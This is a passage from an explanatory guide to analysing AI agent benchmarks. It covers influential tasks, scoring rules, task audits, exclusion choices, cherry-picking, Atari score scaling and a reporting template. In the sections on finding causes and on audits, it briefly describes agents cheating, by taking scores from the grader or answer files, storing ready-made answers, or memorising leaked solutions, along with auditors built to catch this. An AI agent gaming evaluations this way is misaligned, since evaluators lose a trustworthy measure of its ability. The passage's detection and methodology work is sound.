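Here too, the ranking depends on the measure. In the 70 competitions where both systems have a raw score, Claude Code did better in 36, Praxist did better in 33, and they tied in one. Praxist's clearest advantage is its lead of 15 gold medals, which is too large for the five unscored competitions to explain.

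### Medals or partial credit

In November 2026, Dong and colleagues found that medals separated the best models on MLE-bench more clearly than a more detailed score did, although the MLE-World results might suggest replacing medals with such a score. They scored published runs of 27 models in 74 competitions in three ways, then grouped the top ten into tiers of models whose results were too close to separate. They also calculated a saturation index, which is near 0 when the top five are clearly separated and near 1 when their differences are within the noise.

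| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| Medal or no medal | 4 | 0.10 |
| Partial credit up to the gold cutoff | 3 | 0.52 |
| Partial credit with extra credit beyond gold | 3 | 0.73 |

Both partial-credit scores give 0 for doing no better than the median human submission and 1 for reaching the gold cutoff. The third rule allows scores up to 3. Dong and colleagues attribute its poor result to the extreme scores that Kaggle metrics sometimes produce, which add noise to the average.

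Extra credit also gives each competition more influence. With scores up to 3, one competition can add 3/74, or about 0.04, to a model's average, three times as much as a medal can. Without a cap, a few tasks can dominate the average. On ALE-Bench's programming contests, 5 percent of the tasks accounted for 79 percent of an uncapped score that was linear in the contest result.

The top ten on ALE-Bench were tied when the pass mark was the median human's score. Extra credit for scores above that mark split them into three tiers, because nearly half of the runs beat it. On MLE-bench, only 10.8 percent of runs beat the gold cutoff, so extra credit for scores above it could help less.

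These findings are compatible with those of Ko and colleagues, whose agents used a small model with 9 billion parameters. The agents never won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions and won one in nearly every attempt at the insults competition, so medals could separate the methods in only the other seven. Stronger or more varied agents are likely to differ in more competitions, which would give each competition less influence on the ranking.

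## Deciding what to do about an influential task and reporting the check

A deletion check shows which task a result depends on, but not why. The margin on that task may come from a broken scoring script, cheating, a leaked solution, luck or a real difference in ability, and each needs a different response.

### Finding the cause

The easiest step is to confirm that the scores match the logs, that both agents attempted the same version of the task, and that the same rule covered their failed runs. The analyst should then read both agents' transcripts, the records of what each agent did, because a large margin can come from one agent's failure as easily as from the other's success.

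Reading the task files alone misses many faults. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up coding benchmark, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution and flagged 161 of the 731 tasks. The developers then ran four agent configurations on every task and had an AI judge attribute each failure to the model or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had missed. The developers discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, so a defective task often doesn't need to be deleted.

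An audit that covers only failed attempts can't find undeserved wins. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests agents that build other agents, uses an AI auditor to inspect the code and logs of every finished attempt and label it clean, suspicious or cheating. The auditor checks, for example, for ready-made answers stored by problem number.

The analyst should also rerun the task with both agents, fixing the number of runs in advance. The margin will probably shrink even if nothing is wrong, because the analyst picked this task for its large margin and luck probably contributed to it. Replacing the old scores on this task alone would therefore bias the comparison against the leader. The analyst has to rerun every task to update the published result.

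| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring defect | The scorer rejects correct work or accepts wrong work | Repair it and rescore every agent, or exclude the task |
| Cheating | The score comes from the grader or the answer files | Fail the run, close the loophole and keep the task |
| Leaked solution | The agent produces the known answer with little work | Replace the task with a variant, or exclude it for all agents |
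| Luck | The margin disappears in new runs | Keep the task and add runs |
| Real ability | The margin persists and the transcript shows how the agent earned it | Keep the task and name it in the claim |

An agent can win a task repeatedly because it has real ability or because it memorised a leaked solution. Testing it on a variant of the task, such as a kernel task with a different function to speed up, can distinguish the two, because a memorised answer won't work on the variant.

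### When to exclude a task

Excluding a task is justified when the task itself has a fault that would count as a fault whichever agent had gained from it. For example, METR left out the scaling-law experiment because best-of-k scoring rewarded lucky guesses there. The same rule for exclusion has to apply to every task and every agent.

A task is not faulty just because it is influential. Removing the task with the most positive influence on the leader's lead always shrinks that lead, so a policy of dropping such tasks favours the second-placed agent.

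The outlier task may also measure the ability that matters most. Faster GPU code reduces the GPU time later experiments need, so an agent that beats experts only at writing kernels might speed up AI research more than one that is slightly better at everything. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would especially want to know about that strength.

Unusually bad results can matter just as much. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes rare, catastrophic failures of the learning algorithm DQN in nearly every environment tested. In one simple environment, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner and never learned to find the goal. Discarding those runs as outliers would have hidden a weakness in the algorithm.

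### The May 2026 audit

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied one procedure to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An AI auditor looked for unclear or incomplete instructions, environments that conflict with the instructions, and tests that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. It rated a problem as minor if an expert could work around it, and as major if it made the task practically unsolvable as written. It found major problems in 25.7 percent of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. One task's test checked for a connection to an emulated computer at an exact file path that the instructions never mentioned.

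The auditor's basic mode reads only the task files, while a second mode also reads recorded agent runs. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73 percent of a sample of 56 major findings from the basic mode, and with 92 percent of 25 findings from runs on SWE-bench Verified. An automatic flag is a good reason to inspect a task, but a person should confirm the fault before anyone excludes the task.

An auditor that sees the runs might label tasks defective just because agents failed them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that agents had passed some of the tasks with the most serious flags, and that the share passed was sometimes larger than in the basic mode. This makes it less likely that such a bias explains the results, but doesn't rule it out.

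Removing every flagged task raised the average score by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. These three entries show the effect on SWE-bench Verified:

| Entry | All tasks | Without major flags | Without major or minor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar agent, Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
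| Sonar agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 74.8% (15th) | 80.0% (14th) | 88.0% (7th) |

The top three kept their places under both rules. Some agents moved eight places, but only ten of the 500 tasks separated 5th place from 15th in the original ranking. The EPAM agent started ten tasks ahead of the Sonar agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and ended about two behind, so its whole lead came from flagged tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2 ranking changed more. Its leader stayed first, but under the broader rule one entry rose from seventh to second and another fell from fourth to tenth.

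Removing tasks that most agents fail raises nearly everyone's average, so higher scores after the removals don't mean the agents are better than people thought. The published percentages imply that 36 SWE-bench Verified tasks had major flags and that the leading agent passed only six of them.

An audit in the basic mode cost about $0.60 per task, so checking all 75 MLE-bench competitions at that rate would cost about $45. That is cheap enough to audit the whole suite. Auditing only the tasks that favour agent A would miss any defects that favour other agents.

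### How exclusions can decide the winner

Du and colleagues also tested their rule-making agent teams, Relic, on CooperBench, where each test is a pair of features that must work together in one codebase. They compared Relic with Team, an earlier system with a lead agent, under three exclusion rules:

| Pairs excluded | Pairs compared | Relic | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 616 | 388 (63.0%) | 391 (63.5%) |
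| Definite defects | 535 | 383 (71.6%) | 378 (70.7%) |
| All faults found, including ambiguous specifications | 469 | 371 (79.1%) | 349 (74.4%) |

Relic goes from three pairs behind to 22 ahead, a change of 25 pairs. Of these, 17 come from the last step, which depends mostly on judgements about ambiguity. Team had passed 42 of the excluded pairs and Relic 17, which shows that many of the excluded pairs could be solved. The audit ran alongside Relic's own evaluation, which may have drawn attention to faults in pairs that Relic failed. The two systems also used different models. Publishing all three rows lets readers see how much the exclusions matter, but the paper's abstract gives only Relic's 79.1 percent.

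Choosing what to leave out after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*. They combined different choices of datasets, performance measure, averaging method and way of handling missing results, which produced 288 versions of the ranking. Eight methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second in at least one. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, never reached the top two.

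A researcher can get a flattering result without searching all 288 versions. Nießl and colleagues also improved each method's rank one choice at a time, keeping whichever option helped most. Eleven of the 13 methods reached the best rank this procedure could find for them after at most two changes. Each change could seem reasonable to a researcher who hoped for a particular result.

The choice of datasets can by itself change which method ranks first. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. For 46 percent of the methods, they could find four datasets on which that method ranked first, and for 77 percent, four on which it ranked in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent.

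*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes the same point with a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every time series. The method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets chosen for the demonstration, though not on the archive as a whole. A reader who saw only those 20 couldn't tell whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the results.

In the invented seven-task example, B's developer could drop task 1 because its score has no ceiling, which puts B ahead by 0.025. A's developer could drop task 6 because its scores are noisy, which raises A's lead from 0.15 to 0.20. Publishing the results of dropping each of the seven tasks in turn removes the advantage of choosing one.

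### The Atari averages

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, have long had to deal with outlier tasks. They commonly test algorithms on about 55 Atari video games and rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a professional human player. On Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points and the professional earned 17,668, so one unit on the scale equals only 1,411 points. The Rainbow algorithm earned 466,895 points, which is 319 on the rescaled measure.

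*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the agent DreamerV2, warns that a few such games dominate the average. In its game-by-game scores, Rainbow averages 9.12 and a rival algorithm, IQN, averages 8.85, but Video Pinball supplies 64 percent of Rainbow's average. Without that game, IQN leads by 3.77 to 3.37.

The professional's weak result created this outlier. The human record on Video Pinball is about 89 million points, and on a scale where that record counts as 1, Rainbow's score falls from 319 to 0.005. The paper recommends this scale, capped at 1 so that beating the record earns no extra credit.

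| Summary of 55 games | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, professional = 1 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 2.15 |
| Mean, professional = 1 | 9.12 | 8.85 | 11.33 |
| Mean, record = 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Mean, record = 1, capped | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The median and the capped mean both resist outliers, but they rank Rainbow and IQN in opposite orders. The cap also cuts DreamerV2's lead over IQN from 0.23 to 0.07. Nearly all of that cut comes from two games, Up N Down and Assault, on which DreamerV2 scored 7.9 and 2.8 times the record on this scale.

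A cap lowers the averages of strong agents the most. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), capping scores at the record lowers the average of DreamerV2's successor from 74 to 38 percent and that of MuZero from 66 to 34 percent, while the weaker PPO stays at 21 percent. These reductions are a drawback only if performance beyond the record is valuable.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticise the median because an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. They recommend the interquartile mean, a trimmed mean that averages the middle half of the scores pooled from all runs of all games. It varies less between sets of runs than the median does, but they also found that the ranking of algorithms can depend on which summary is used.

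*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) uses the interquartile mean because easy games such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull would otherwise inflate the average.

### What each response changes

Research suites are much smaller than the Atari suite, so trimming half of the results discards more of the information an evaluator wants. On seven tasks with equal numbers of runs, the interquartile mean keeps three and a half tasks' worth of results. It may discard the hardest tasks, on which only the best agent makes progress.

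Applied to the invented seven-task example, the alternatives give very different leads:

| Response | A's lead | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plain mean | +0.150 | Which agent has the higher total score? |
| Cap scores at 1 | +0.107 | Which agent gets closer to the reference solutions, with no credit for beating them? |
| Median paired difference | 0.000 | Which agent is ahead on the middle task? |
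| Interquartile mean of the paired differences | 0.000 | Which agent is ahead on the middle half of the differences? |
| Interquartile mean of each agent's scores | +0.111 | Which agent has the better middling scores, even if they come from different tasks? |
| Exclude task 1 | −0.025 | Which agent is better at the other six tasks? |

The two trimmed results differ because trimming each agent's scores separately breaks the pairing. A's average then leaves out most of task 1, where A did very well, while B's average leaves out all of task 1, where B did very badly. Trimming the paired differences is better for comparing two agents.

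Capping lowers A's lead but doesn't change its margin on any of the other six tasks, so B still leads without task 1.

Only new tasks provide new evidence about the ability an outlier task tests. Suppose task 1 tests kernel writing, and A wins three new kernel tasks by 0.10 each. If all ten tasks count equally, A leads by 0.135, but kernel tasks make up 40 percent of the benchmark instead of 14. If the four kernel tasks share the weight of the original one, A's lead falls to 0.032. The second version keeps the original balance of skills and measures kernel writing better.

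For a ranking that is already public, the best default is to keep the published average, name the influential task in the claim, and also report the result without that task. A cap makes sense when results beyond the reference have no practical value, or when the scale creates the outlier, as on Video Pinball. Anyone who switches averages after seeing the scores should report the original one too.

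### A reporting template

A complete report of the check fits in nine lines, which the table below fills in for two comparisons from Du and colleagues. The first uses their leave-one-workload-out table, where a workload is one of ten software projects. The second, for which the paper gives the results of every run, compares rules that the software enforces with rules that agents only read.

| Item | Relic against the same team without its rules | Enforced rules against rules as text |
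|---|---|---|
| Claim | Relic completes more requirements in full | Enforcement completes more requirements in full |
| Unit | Workload (10), with two models and three runs each | Workload (10), with one model and three runs |
| Full result | +6.51 points | +7.18 points |
| Range over deletions | +5.39 to +7.98 | +4.27 to +8.21 |
| Most influential task | W01, Mini Blobstore (gain rises without it) | W04, PDF Reformatter (gain falls without it) |
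| Reversals | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest reversing set | At least 4 workloads | 7 workloads |
| 95% t interval across workloads | Between 2.5 to 10.5 and −1.8 to 14.8 | −1.0 to 15.4 |
| Per-task scores released | No | Yes |

Both gains survive every deletion. The leave-one-out table covers two models, though, while the paper's headline gain of 5.71 points covers three.

Relic's largest gain was about 16.6 points, on W04, and its largest loss was about 6.7, on W01. The other workloads must fall between these values, which gives the bounds in the first column. Three workloads could account for at most 49.8 of the 65.1 total points, so reversing the result requires removing at least four. The t interval is narrowest if the other eight workloads had equal gains and widest if their gains were as far apart as these limits allow.

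The published interval for the first comparison, 2.8 to 10.5, is close to the narrowest possible. Where the paper describes its resampling, it redraws runs within each workload, which leaves out variation between workloads.

The run-by-run results for the second comparison show that two workloads, W03 and W04, supply 77 percent of the total gain. W04 has only four requirements, so completing one of them in a single run adds 0.8 points to the average over all ten workloads. The smallest reversing set is large because enforcement did worse on only one workload and tied on two, but several of the other gains are tiny. The interval across workloads includes zero, while the paper's own interval runs from 3.5 to 10.9.

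The sentence "Relic's advantage is robust, because it held up in ten out of ten independent tests" would be misleading about the first comparison, because any two of those tests share eight workloads and are therefore far from independent. The paper claims only that no single workload explains the direction of the result, which is correct.

A sound version would read, "Across ten workloads and two models, Relic completed 6.5 points more of the requirements than the same team without its rules. The gain stayed between 5.4 and 8.0 points whichever workload we left out, but an interval across workloads might include zero."

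### When only category averages are public

Many papers report averages by category and no scores for single tasks. A reader can still calculate the exact effect of dropping a whole category, because a category of n tasks with averages a for agent A and b for agent B contributes n × (a − b) to A's total lead. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the averages also limit A's margin on any one task:

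largest possible margin = min(1, n × a) − max(0, n × b − (n − 1))

A can't have scored more on one task than its total for the category. B's score on that task is lowest if B got full marks on all the others. An invented benchmark with ten tasks shows how to use the limit:

| Category | Tasks | Agent A | Agent B | Contribution to A's lead | Largest possible margin on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
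| Language | 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vision | 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Kernels | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.60 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.20 | |

Deleting any single task cannot put B ahead, because A's total lead is 1.20 and no task's margin can exceed 1.00. Deleting two tasks might put B ahead, since A could have won two language tasks by 1.80 in total. Deleting all six language and kernel tasks would, because B leads on vision. The smallest set of tasks whose deletion puts B ahead therefore has between two and six tasks.

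The same reasoning works with other score limits, such as AgentHPOBench's cap of −1 to 1. If scores have no limit, the average of a category with several tasks does not bound the result on any single task. For example, A could have won one kernel task by 5.00 and lost the other by 4.40, and the table would look the same.
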